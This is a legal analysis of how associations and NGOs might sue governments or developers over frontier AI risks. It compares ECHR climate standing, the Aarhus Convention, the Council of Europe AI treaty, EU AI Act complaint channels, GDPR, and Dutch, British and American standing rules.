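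Greenhouse gases come from farming, heating, transport and most other ordinary activities, so the Court could not trace the harm to a specific source as it does in pollution cases. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a regulator could inspect them much as it inspects chemical plants. This makes a duty to regulate easier to define for AI than for emissions, and the effects of neglecting it easier to trace.

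But the Court relaxed its rules for climate change because climate change is unlike pollution from a chemical plant. The more convincingly an association presents frontier AI as an ordinary dangerous activity with known operators, the more its case resembles *Cannavacciuolo*, in which associations had no standing. If it instead stresses that the danger is diffuse and global, it moves closer to the climate exception but loses the advantage of a clear source. It can probably argue that the danger has a specific source but no specific victims, though no climate or pollution case has yet combined the two in quite that way.

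**Irreversibility and future people.** Nobody could undo a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, so the irreversibility argument is strong for AI if judges accept that the catastrophe might happen. The argument about generations is harder to apply, because the Court worried about climate harms falling on people who cannot yet vote. With AI, current voters are themselves in danger, perhaps within a few years, so their rights are more directly at stake, but they can also better defend themselves at elections.

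**Developers abroad.** The Court can hear complaints only against parties to the European Convention, which do not include the United States or China. Applicants also usually cannot sue a party for harm it causes them from abroad. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), six young people living in Portugal brought a climate case against Portugal and 32 other states. The Court found that only Portugal had jurisdiction over them, and it rejected their complaint against Portugal because they had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

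A French resident could thus complain about what France does, but France can do little about a model that a company trains in California. France might argue that its own efforts would make no difference, but the Court rejected that argument from Switzerland, holding that a state is responsible if reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* calls this a novel use of the test, because Switzerland alone could not materially change the applicants' circumstances.

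The words about mitigating harm may be useful in AI cases. A state can require hospitals and power companies to strengthen their computer systems, and laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA, wherever the AI model comes from. These measures resemble the adaptation measures that the Court expects of states in climate cases, such as protecting people from heatwaves. A complaint that a government had neglected such measures would be easier to prove than one that it should have stopped a foreign company. Britain would be more exposed than most states to a complaint about AI development itself, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

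### The best case on each side

A lawyer for the association would probably argue first that if associations cannot sue, nobody can enforce the duty to regulate until people have died. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court confirmed that this duty covers an activity's inherent risks as well as actual harm. Evelyne Schmid and Véronique Boillet, law professors from Lausanne, told the Court in that case that the duty to create a protective legal framework can apply even where a danger has no specific source.

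*Cannavacciuolo* gives the association some help on the merits. Scientific uncertainty about how the pollution had affected a particular resident did not alone release Italy from its duty, which included investigating how serious the danger was. By analogy, a government that had never tried to assess the risks of frontier AI could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody knew how large they were.

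Darian Pavli, one of the judges who decided the Swiss case, offers a broader justification in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026). He compares the standing of climate associations to class actions, in which a group can challenge a serious combined harm even though each member may have suffered only a little. Legal systems already allow such collective remedies in consumer protection and data protection, among other fields. He also thinks the argument about future generations need not be the main justification for association standing. If so, an AI association could avoid its most awkward comparison with climate change.

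The government could reply that Pavli was defending a solution to what he calls a "unique challenge", and that the Court accepted it only after finding, on evidence no state contested, that the danger was real. An AI association would be asking for the same privilege before establishing the danger. If a disputed threat to everybody were enough, associations could bring complaints about nuclear weapons or virus research, and the ban on *actio popularis* would mean little. In *Athanassoglou*, the Court left the regulation of nuclear power to democratic decision, and a judge might well see no reason to treat AI differently.

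The government currently has the better argument, and standing is the weakest step in the association's case. *Cannavacciuolo*, a recent judgment, is directly against the association on this point. Seven judges decided that case, and the 17-judge Grand Chamber could disagree, but it would want something like the IPCC's reports to justify a second exception. The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI. If governments came to accept that panel's findings as they accept the IPCC's, the association's position on standing would improve considerably. Its complaint on the merits would already be respectable against a state that had done nothing.

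### Claims that might get further

An association can still go to Strasbourg over its own rights. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court confirmed that, under certain conditions, an organisation can be a victim if the authorities refuse it information that they already hold. The Court had accepted this in 2021 for French associations that wanted information about a planned nuclear waste site. An organisation that monitors AI could ask its government for the results of safety tests on a model, and complain under Article 10, on freedom of expression, if the government refused without justification. The government might cite national security or trade secrets, perhaps rightly, but it would have to give reasons, and the organisation would not have to prove that the model endangers anybody.

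*Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway* (2025) suggests another possibility. The case concerned ten licences that Norway granted in 2016 to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. The Court held that before a state authorises an activity that might cause serious climate harm, it must assess the effects in good faith, using the best available science, and consult the public while all options are still open. Norway had postponed part of the assessment, but the Court found no violation because Norway would still have to carry out a full assessment before any extraction.

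Applied to AI, this would mean a duty to study a dangerous model before approving it. The Court has not extended the duty to AI, and the duty would be of little use where a company needs no approval to release a model. But if a state introduced licences for frontier models, an association could argue that the state had to assess the risks properly before issuing them.

People who have already suffered harm do not face the special obstacles that applicants in climate cases do, because the Court said in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that its strict test does not apply to complaints about a specific loss. If criminals used an AI agent to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, her family could rely on *Öneryıldız*, provided the government had known about the weakness and done nothing. A judgment in their favour might lead to rules that prevented a worse disaster, as long as the first was small.

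## What existing treaties and EU law offer civil society over AI

It is hard for an organisation to bring a complaint about AI to the European Court of Human Rights, but it can try other instruments. Some deal specifically with AI, and others with the environment or personal data. They differ in who may use them, against whom and over what, and in whether a court can make an authority act if it ignores a complaint. No court can yet be relied on to make an authority act on the gravest risks from frontier AI.

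### Data centres under the Aarhus Convention

Frontier models run in data centres, which use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. Data centres are not on the Aarhus Convention's 1998 list of activities that need public participation, but combustion plants with a heat input of at least 50 megawatts are. At 40 per cent efficiency, backup generators that can supply 20 megawatts of electricity would reach that threshold if the authority counts them together. The list also includes any other activity for which national law requires an environmental impact assessment with public participation. A large data centre will often qualify under one of these two categories, and an environmental organisation can then take part in the decision and challenge the permit under Article 9(2).

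If the operator later runs its generators for longer than the permit allows, the organisation may be able to sue the operator or the inspectorate under Article 9(3). A national court can therefore make the authority comply with environmental law, but that law barely covers what the company does inside the building. A judge could annul the permit because the authority overlooked the effect on a local river, but not because the company plans to train a dangerous model there.

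In June 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on AI companies to disclose their environmental impact and to power their facilities with renewable electricity by 2030 (Fortune, 2026). Aarhus helps with disclosure mainly where a public authority holds the information, because it gives nobody a right to demand documents from an ordinary private company. The authority cannot use commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. This rule should cover the exhaust from a data centre's own generators. It is less clear whether it covers electricity consumption, since the emissions may come from a power station elsewhere.

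In December 2026 ClientEarth and Leitmotiv, a Dutch digital agency, filed a complaint about OpenAI's emissions with the Special Procedures of the UN Human Rights Council, who are independent experts. *Lawyers challenge OpenAI with complaint to the UN Human Rights Council* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the two groups' estimate that the company's emissions from then to 2030 could exceed what Norway and Ireland together emit in a year. The complaint asks the experts to clarify OpenAI's responsibilities on climate change and what it must tell the public. The experts can write to companies and publish their views, but they cannot issue binding orders. The Aarhus Convention would have been little use, because OpenAI is a private company based in a country that never joined the treaty.

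### An engineered virus as an environmental danger

Scholars have paid little attention to how Aarhus applies to AI. In *Dawn of a new information frontier?*, Whittaker and Weaver (2025) call the connection between AI and the right to environmental information underexplored, and they examine whether using AI complies with the treaty's procedures. A more ambitious argument is that Aarhus covers some of the harm AI might help people cause, and this argument is strongest for harm from biological weapons.

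The Aarhus Convention does not define "environment", so lawyers usually borrow the definition of environmental information in Article 2(3). That definition covers air, water, soil and biological diversity, including genetically modified organisms, as well as activities likely to affect them, and human health. If someone used an AI model to make a virus more contagious, the altered virus would be a genetically modified organism, and it might reach people through the air or through animals. A rule meant to prevent this would therefore relate to the environment, and an organisation could rely on Article 9(3) if someone broke it.

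The Compliance Committee has read Article 9(3) broadly enough that this argument might succeed. In its findings on Austria, it said the article covers any law that may help protect the environment or may harm it, even a law on tax or transport. The EU Courts have also treated a technical rule for the car market and rules on the health risks of genetically modified soybeans as environmental law.

But Article 2(3) covers human health only to the extent that the state of the environment affects it, or that an activity harms it through the environment. A government would answer that a disease passing from one person to another is a matter of public health. If spreading through the air between two people were enough to bring a disease under Article 2(3), quarantine rules would be environmental law too, and few judges would want to read the article that broadly.

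Causation is also a problem. When the European Commission authorised the modified soybean, it approved the organism itself. A regulator that lets a company release an AI model approves something that causes harm only if a user decides to make a weapon, finds the materials and succeeds. It is hard to call that release "likely" to affect the environment, even if the possible harm is enormous.

The claimant would also have to identify a rule that somebody had broken. EU law requires laboratories to assess the risks of modified microorganisms and keep them contained. An organisation could plausibly use Article 9(3) against an authority that knew of an unsafe laboratory and did nothing. So the argument probably covers the laboratory but not the model. It would not help with a system that escaped its developer's control, unless the system did damage through something like a chemical plant or a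 waterworks.

### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe, the 46-state organisation to which the Strasbourg Court belongs, opened its treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the United States, Canada and Japan joined the negotiations, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers.

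The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) treats public and private actors differently. A state must apply it to AI activities of public authorities and of companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, which includes most of what frontier developers do, the state must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". Under the explanatory report, these other measures can be voluntary. A government could therefore rely on a code of conduct that developers wrote for themselves, and it would be hard to prove that this breached the treaty.

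A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) also criticised the unclear position of the private sector. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, but they must still respect human rights law, and a system that also has civilian uses remains covered for those uses. The Opinio Juris article therefore slightly overstates this exemption by describing it as a blanket one. National defence is outside the treaty altogether.

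The exemption for research may matter more for frontier AI. The treaty does not apply to the development of systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model might escape or be stolen before its developer releases it. An organisation could argue that the treaty applies to the testing of such a model, but it would first have to know the model existed.

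States must provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, and let "persons concerned" complain to an authority. They must also ensure that relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and, where appropriate, made available to the people affected. These provisions would help someone who lost a welfare payment because of a faulty algorithm much more than an organisation worried about a catastrophe that has not happened. States must provide remedies only so far as their other international obligations already require them, and the drafters did not intend to create new human rights. The explanatory report accepts that redress may sometimes include complaints by public interest organisations, but leaves this to national law. Unlike Aarhus, the treaty does not deem any organisation to have an interest.

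The provision on consultation is similarly loose. States must "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI receive public discussion "as appropriate", but they can choose the topics, timing and method. A survey or a citizens' jury would satisfy it. Unlike Aarhus, the Framework Convention does not tie consultation to particular decisions, so a court would have no decision to annul.

Each state must have a body with the powers and expertise to oversee compliance independently and impartially. A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, supervises the treaty internationally, and each state must report to it within two years of joining. The conference may hold public hearings, but there is no committee of independent experts to which the public can complain. Governments that disagree about the treaty are to negotiate or use any other peaceful means they choose.

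It is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including Britain and the United States, but only one ratification. That came on 15 May 2026 from the EU, which is not a member state. Even if four more arrived before the end of 2026, the treaty could not enter into force until April 2027 because of a three-month waiting period.

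The Framework Convention's main value to civil society may be as evidence before the European Court of Human Rights, which cited Aarhus against Turkey even though Turkey had never joined it. The Framework Convention requires states to adopt measures that take account of the severity and probability of harm from AI, and that include testing before first use where appropriate. States must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses they think are incompatible with human rights. An association could cite these duties to show that European governments regard some regulation as necessary. The government would reply, with some justification, that the duties leave nearly every choice to the state.

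### Who may complain under the AI Act

When the EU ratified the Framework Convention, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors through its AI Act, a 2024 regulation. So within the EU, what an organisation can do about a private developer depends mostly on that Act.

Unlike the Strasbourg Court, the AI Act can reach developers abroad. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are established. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties are definite rules that a developer can break, which organisations lacked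 in Strasbourg.

Article 85 also gives a broad right to complain. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* quotes the version in force since July 2026, which lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. This is the national body that polices products on sale. The complainant need not be a victim, have members or have existed for a minimum period. If an employer used AI to read its workers' emotions, which the Act generally bans, an organisation with no connection to the workers could report it. But the authority only has to take the complaint "into account" in its surveillance work. Article 85 sets no deadline and gives the complainant no right to a decision.

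It also does not cover the duties on frontier models, because national authorities do not enforce them. Only the Commission does, through its AI Office. Article 89 of the EU AI Act gives the right to complain to the AI Office about a model to "downstream providers", the companies that build their own products on someone else's model. They must name the rule concerned and explain why they think the developer broke it. An organisation that studies a model's dangers but does not build products on it has no right to complain under this article.

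The July 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus expanded the AI Office's supervisory powers from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The Office is now solely responsible for most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and its authority also covers AI within very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including law enforcement and the administration of justice, which national authorities supervise instead, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. A complaint about a developer's own chatbot would therefore presumably go to the AI Office under Article 85, while one about the underlying model would not.

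In practice, the AI Office accepts complaints from outsiders. The European Commission runs an online complaints tool and a separate anonymous channel for people who work with AI companies. It promises complainants a reference number and confidentiality, and will tell them if their complaint falls outside its remit. With their consent, it may pass the complaint to a national authority.

### The scientific panel and consumer lawsuits

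An organisation might persuade the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then investigate, and it can demand documents, test the model, and ultimately order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission would find an alert from the panel much harder to ignore than a letter from a campaign group. But nobody outside the panel can make it issue an alert, and the Commission doesn't have to act on one.

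The other possibility is to sue the developer. The Act is on the list of EU laws that consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions, lawsuits brought for consumers as a group. National governments designate the organisations that may bring them. To bring cases in other EU countries, an organisation must be non-profit, independent and able to show 12 months of public activity protecting consumers. An organisation seeking an order to stop an infringement effectively has public-interest standing, because it needs no mandate from any consumer and does not have to prove that anyone has suffered a loss.

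A representative action on behalf of consumers is the most promising route in the AI Act, but it has not been tested against a frontier developer's duties on systemic risk. The infringement must harm consumers' collective interests or be capable of harming them. A judge might accept that these interests include surviving a pandemic, though legislators probably had misleading contracts and unsafe appliances in mind. The developer would also argue that only the Commission may enforce the rules on models, which would end the case if the judge agreed. If the judge rejected that argument, the court could restrain the company but could not order the AI Office to act.

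### Why an organisation cannot compel the AI Office

Suppose an organisation has good evidence that a developer released a model without checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The organisation reports this to the AI Office, gets a reference number, and hears nothing for a year.

The EU treaties allow lawsuits against institutions that fail to act. A private party can normally sue only over an act that the institution should have addressed to them, or one that would concern them directly and individually. The organisation was owed no decision, and it would fail the test of individual concern, as the families in *Carvalho* did. Most of the Commission's powers over models are also discretionary, so even a claimant with standing would struggle to show that the Commission had to use them. National courts cannot give orders to an EU institution.

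The European Commission's *Recital 170* page reproduces the legislature's statement that EU and national law already provide effective remedies to people whose rights are harmed by AI. This may well be true for someone whom an algorithm unfairly refused a loan, but it does little to address a risk that everyone shares.

EU competition law shows that the legislature had an alternative. If a business with a legitimate interest complains to the Commission about a cartel, the Commission may decline to pursue the complaint because it has other priorities, but it must reject the complaint formally and give reasons. The complainant can then challenge the rejection in the General Court.

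Under the AI Act, developers have better access to the courts than civil society does. A company can ask the EU Courts to annul a fine or an order to withdraw its model, because the Commission addresses that decision to the company. Nobody has a comparable right to go to court when the AI Office is too lenient. A cautious official will notice that only strict decisions can lead to lawsuits.

An environmental organisation could request internal review, which does not require it to show individual concern. The AI Act includes health and environmental protection among its aims, and it does not matter that the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) relied on the EU's power over the internal market. The safest request would concern the duty to document a model's energy consumption. A request about biological weapons would have to rely on the protection of human health,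 and the judges would probably worry that accepting it would turn all health law into environmental law. The organisation would also have to show that the AI Office was obliged to act, and if the organisation won, the Office would only have to reconsider.

If the Commission refuses a request for documents without good grounds, a court can compel it to disclose them. An organisation can use this right of access without showing any interest in the matter. However, a developer's trade secrets will often justify a refusal, and a ruling can take years, as it did over the pesticide documents. The European Ombudsman can investigate whether the AI Office has neglected a complaint, but cannot make the Office reopen the case.

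### Data protection as a comparison

Europeans who complain about the misuse of their personal data have stronger rights. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a complainant can take the data protection authority to court if it does not deal with the complaint, or does not report progress within three months. She can also challenge the authority's decision, and the Court of Justice held in 2023 that national judges must fully review its substance. The authority keeps some discretion and need not impose a penalty for every breach.

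Article 80 extends these rights to organisations. Under its first paragraph, an individual can ask a non-profit organisation that works on data protection to complain or sue on her behalf. Its second paragraph lets each state authorise such organisations to act without an individual's mandate. In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (2022), the Court of Justice accepted a lawsuit by a German consumer federation that had no mandate and had not identified a particular person whose data the company had misused. The federation only had to identify a group of people whose rights the company's practices might affect.

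Article 80(2) of the GDPR, like the rule on standing in Article 9(3) of Aarhus, unhelpfully leaves discretion to states, which can decline to use the GDPR provision. Where a state has used it, an organisation can complain in the public interest and the authority must deal with the complaint. The AI Act gives organisations no equivalent right to complain to the AI Office.

The GDPR can affect frontier AI. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. But an organisation's complaint under the GDPR has to concern personal data, such as scraped medical records used to train a model. A model's ability to explain how to culture a virus might not involve any personal data.

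The table shows what each instrument offers against an unlawful decision, non-enforcement and legislative inaction.

| Instrument | Unlawful decision | Non-enforcement | Legislative inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus Convention | Environmental organisations can challenge permits for many large data centres | Those who meet national criteria can act on breaches of environmental law, but probably not on the dangers of a model | Nothing |
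| Framework Convention on AI, once in force | A complaint for people whose human rights AI violates; for organisations, only if national law allows it | The same, plus an independent national oversight body | States must address the risks, but the public has no international body to complain to |
| AI Act, complaints | No right for organisations to challenge a lenient decision about a model | Anyone can complain about AI systems, but only downstream providers have a formal right to complain about models; no right to a decision | Nothing |
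| AI Act, scientific panel | No power to overturn a decision | The panel can alert the AI Office, which may act | Nothing |
| AI Act, representative actions | Nothing against the authority | Designated organisations can sue the company instead, though perhaps not over systemic risk | Nothing |
| GDPR, Article 80 | Organisations can challenge the authority's decision on a complaint, with a mandate or where the state dispenses with one | On the same terms, they can make the authority deal with a complaint about personal data | Nothing |

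## Domestic rights of action in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States

The treaties and EU laws on AI give organisations almost no way to sue a government for failing to make adequate rules, but some national courts go further. Dutch judges have twice ordered their government to do more about climate change, in cases brought by organisations on other people's behalf. British judges hear such organisations quite readily, but will not order Parliament to pass a law. Federal judges in the United States require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury. When four American non-profits tried to halt frontier AI development in November 2026, they sued companies instead of the government, and did so in a Californian state court, where the rules on injury differ.

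### The Dutch collective action

Dutch law ordinarily requires anyone who starts a lawsuit to have a personal interest in it, as Osborne Clarke's *Group actions* explains. Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code makes an exception for foundations and associations that sue to protect similar interests of other people. Global Legal Post's *The Netherlands* dates the article to 1994, when it allowed organisations to seek a declaration or an injunction but not damages. A reform in January 2020 allowed claims for damages but also set stricter conditions, because legislators worried about people setting up foundations mainly to profit from mass claims.

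The organisation's statutes must cover the interests it defends, and it must be sufficiently representative of the people who have those interests. It must also have tried to settle the dispute, and the dispute must have a close enough connection with the Netherlands. Chambers' *Collective Redress and Class Actions* (2025) lists further conditions, including enough money to run the case and enough control over it, a public website about the organisation's governance, and experience of collective actions.

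A new campaign group could hardly meet all of these conditions. But the article, in the English text given in Rechtspraak's *New Dutch legislation on collective actions*, lets a judge waive the detailed conditions on governance, money and expertise if the action has "an idealistic purpose and a very limited financial interest". The organisation then cannot claim damages, but a group that wants a safer AI policy would have little need of them.

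The waiver does not cover the basic requirement to be representative. La Gro (2026), a Dutch law firm, reports a Supreme Court ruling that a "not negligible" membership base is not enough. The Court also held that appeal judges must consider the organisation as it stands when they decide, so a group can recruit supporters while its case continues. It is less clear how much support judges will expect when a group is not asking for money. In 2023 the lower house of the Dutch parliament asked the government to consider stricter requirements for idealistic organisations.

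### Urgenda and Bonaire

The best-known use of Article 3:305a is *Urgenda*. The Urgenda foundation wanted the Dutch state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020, which was more than the government planned. A court in The Hague ordered the cut in 2015, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019.

The Dutch Supreme Court based the state's duty on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The state objected that Urgenda could not have applied to the European Court of Human Rights, because a foundation cannot be a victim of climate change. The Supreme Court answered that the European Court's rules on standing apply only to applications made to that court. Under Dutch law, Urgenda could combine the interests of everyone living in the Netherlands in one claim, and the Supreme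 Court cited Article 9(3) of the Aarhus Convention in support.

The state also argued that the order amounted to an instruction to legislate, which Dutch judges may not give. The Supreme Court read that prohibition narrowly, holding that judges may not order a law with particular contents but can order the state to reach a result by means of its own choosing. The Netherlands just met the target, partly because of the pandemic.

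In a more recent case, Greenpeace Netherlands and eight residents of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that belongs to the Netherlands, complained that the state was doing too little to protect the islanders from climate change. In September 2024 the District Court of The Hague let Greenpeace proceed but not the residents. According to Climate Case Chart's *Greenpeace Netherlands and 8 citizens of Bonaire v. The Netherlands*, Greenpeace's claim already covered the residents' interests, and they had not shown that climate change affected them in a way that justified separate claims. The Strasbourg Court had treated the Swiss association and its four members in much the same way five months earlier.

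Greenpeace won in January 2026. Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights* (2026) explains that the court found violations of the right to private and family life and of the ban on discrimination. The court ordered the state to write economy-wide emission targets into national legislation, including interim targets up to 2050, and to have an adaptation plan for Bonaire by 2030, but it did not prescribe any figures. Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026) calls the remedy procedural and "dialogue-oriented".

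The Bonaire order deals with legislative inaction more directly than anything under Aarhus, because it requires the state to legislate. A court could do the same for AI by ordering the government to set out in law how it will assess and limit the dangers of frontier models, while leaving the law's contents to parliament. But a first-instance court decided Bonaire, and other Dutch judges need not follow its decision.

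### A Dutch ruling against an algorithm

Dutch organisations have also used Article 3:305a against software. Several civil rights organisations and a trade union challenged the legislation behind SyRI, a government system that combined tax, benefits, housing and other records to flag people who might be committing fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation violated the right to private life and had no binding effect. The state had not disclosed how the system calculated risk, so the court could not check whether it discriminated against poor people or migrants. The government did not appeal.

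Dutch judges may not test a statute against the Dutch constitution, but the constitution requires them not to apply a statute that conflicts with a binding treaty right. The organisations could therefore challenge the SyRI statute itself, whereas under the Aarhus Convention they would have had to challenge an official's misapplication of it.

In *SyRI* the state was using the algorithm on its own population. A claim about frontier AI would concern a danger that private companies create, mostly abroad, so it would have to follow *Urgenda* instead. The 25 per cent emissions cut in *Urgenda* came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the Dutch government had accepted that developed countries needed to cut that much, but no comparable figure exists for AI.

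Because only the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on frontier models, the Dutch government could also argue that EU law leaves it little power to regulate them itself. It could not make that argument about protecting hospitals and waterworks from AI-assisted attacks, so a claim about such protection would be easier to win, both in Dutch courts and at the European Court of Human Rights.

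### The sufficient-interest test in Britain

In England and Wales, the Senior Courts Act 1981 requires a claimant in judicial review to have a "sufficient interest" in the matter, and judges interpret this generously. In 1994 the World Development Movement, a campaign group, challenged £234 million of British aid for a hydroelectric dam on the Pergau river in Malaysia. Neither the group nor its members had a personal stake in the aid. The High Court heard the case because the issue was important, the group had expertise, and no other challenger was likely to come forward. It then held the aid unlawful because the project was so uneconomic that it did not serve the purpose for which Parliament had authorised aid.

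Public-interest standing in England has limits. In 2022 the High Court held that Good Law Project, a campaigning organisation with very broad aims, had no standing to challenge how the government had filled senior posts during the pandemic. In the same case, the Runnymede Trust, a race equality charity, had standing to argue that the government had neglected its duty to consider equality, and it won on that point. In a case about AI, an organisation that specialises in AI safety would resemble Runnymede more than Good Law Project. It would have to sue promptly, and within three months at most.

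The test is therefore no great obstacle, but it is hard to find a decision to review. The Joint Committee on Human Rights explains in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones. Developers cooperate voluntarily with the government's AI Security Institute, which has no statutory powers. A company needs no permission to release a frontier model in Britain, so there is no such decision for a judge to annul.

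In 2022, Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and Good Law Project persuaded the High Court that the UK government's net zero strategy was unlawful. They could rely on the Climate Change Act 2008, which required ministers to have policies that would meet the carbon budgets and to explain them to Parliament, but there is no similar statute on AI.

### Why a British court will not order a law

In July 2024 the British government said it would seek to legislate on the developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later it had introduced no AI bill (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). An organisation might consider asking a court to hold ministers to that statement.

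In 2008 Stuart Wheeler, a businessman, asked the High Court to make the British government hold a referendum on the Lisbon Treaty. The government had promised a referendum on the proposed EU constitution but refused one on the treaty that replaced it. The court rejected his claim. It reasoned that even if the government had promised a referendum on the Lisbon Treaty, keeping that promise would have required a bill, and ministers introduce bills as members of Parliament. Ordering them to introduce one would have interfered with Parliament's proceedings, which the Bill of Rights of 1689 protects from the courts.

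Human rights law does not help either. The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for public authorities to violate rights under the European Convention, including by failing to act, but section 6(6) excludes a failure to propose legislation to Parliament or to pass it. A judge can declare an existing statute incompatible with the Convention, sometimes because of what it leaves out, but cannot make a declaration where there is no statute. The Act also limits claims to people whom the European Court of Human Rights would regard as victims, so an organisation may find it harder to sue under the Act than to bring an ordinary judicial review.

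The same government failure could thus lead a Dutch court to issue an order and a British court to dismiss the case. The British position can be defended on democratic grounds, because voters can remove a government that breaks its promises, but it is less satisfactory when the harm might occur before the next election. An association that lost in the domestic courts could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights, if that court ever extended its special test for climate associations to AI.

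### What the parliamentary committee recommended

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, began examining AI in July 2025 and published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The committee concluded that AI endangers the right to an effective remedy. People often do not know that a public body or employer has used AI in a decision about them, and those who do know may be unable to find out why the system produced its result. Several companies may have contributed to the system, and developers can pass legal liability on to customers who know less about it.

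The Committee recommended an AI Bill and a single independent regulator that would be the central point of contact for people with concerns. Rijo counts 20 formal recommendations among the Committee's 59 findings. One would prohibit the development of very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including AI that can evade effective human control. Other high-risk systems would need prior approval.

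The published summary of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' proposals concentrates on individuals who have suffered from a decision and does not include group claims or standing for organisations. But prior approval might help organisations more than a new rule on standing would. Anyone with a sufficient interest could ask a judge to review a regulator's decision to approve a system, or a refusal to enforce the prohibition. The Committee's plan would in effect replace some legislative inaction with decisions and non-enforcement that could be unlawful, which British courts are used to reviewing.

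The government's response was due by 14 November 2026. On 1 December, Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained that ministers had still not issued one. The signatories asked for a bill, a regulator, certain prohibitions and ratification of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but not for a right to sue.

In November 2026, *Empowering people to hold tech accountable*, from the British think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), proposed that Parliament let non-governmental organisations bring public-interest claims against technology companies. It also proposed opt-out collective actions, in which an organisation can sue for a whole group without collecting everyone's consent, and a limit on claimants' costs like the one in judicial review. Ministers could introduce some of this quickly through secondary legislation on data protection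 and consumer law. These proposals all concern lawsuits against companies for breaking existing law, so they would not help anyone who complained that the law itself was inadequate.

### Injury in American federal courts

The US Constitution confines federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a claimant needs a concrete injury of her own, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and a judgment would probably remedy.

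Congress can do little to relax the injury requirement for standing. The Endangered Species Act allows "any person" to sue over violations. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, used it to challenge a rule that exempted American projects abroad from consultation about endangered animals. Two members had visited the habitats of crocodiles in Egypt and of elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka, and hoped to return some day. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a vague wish to return did not establish an imminent injury. It added that Congress cannot turn the public's general interest in the government following the law into an individual right to sue.

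The same limit applies to the Clean Air Act, which has the best-known American citizen-suit clause. Any person may sue a polluter who breaks an emission standard, or sue the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to perform a mandatory duty. The claimant must normally give 60 days' notice. If the EPA misses a deadline for reviewing an air quality standard, an organisation can get a court to set a new deadline. This resembles the access to justice in Article 9(3) of Aarhus, except that the organisation must identify a member affected by the pollution.

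When an organization has many members, a small risk to each can make injury to some of them probable. In 2006 a US federal appeals court heard a challenge by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) to the continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The added lifetime risk of skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000 for each person. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so the court expected two to four of them to develop cancer, and it granted standing.

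This reasoning works only if each member's risk is independent of the others'. With 500,000 members, the expected number of cancers is 2.5, and the chance that at least one member gets cancer is about 92 per cent. If an AI model has a 1-in-200,000 chance of killing everybody, the expected number of deaths among the members is also 2.5, but the chance that any member dies is only 1 in 200,000. A judge who asks whether some member will probably be harmed would therefore hear the pesticide case and dismiss the AI case. The Supreme Court has since made even the pesticide argument doubtful, by refusing in 2009 to infer standing from the statistical likelihood that an activity would affect some member of an organisation.

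An organisation also cannot easily claim an injury of its own. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion challenged the relaxation of rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The groups argued that they had diverted money and effort from other work to oppose it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument, saying that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". It acknowledged that perhaps nobody could sue, and said that some questions belong to the political process.

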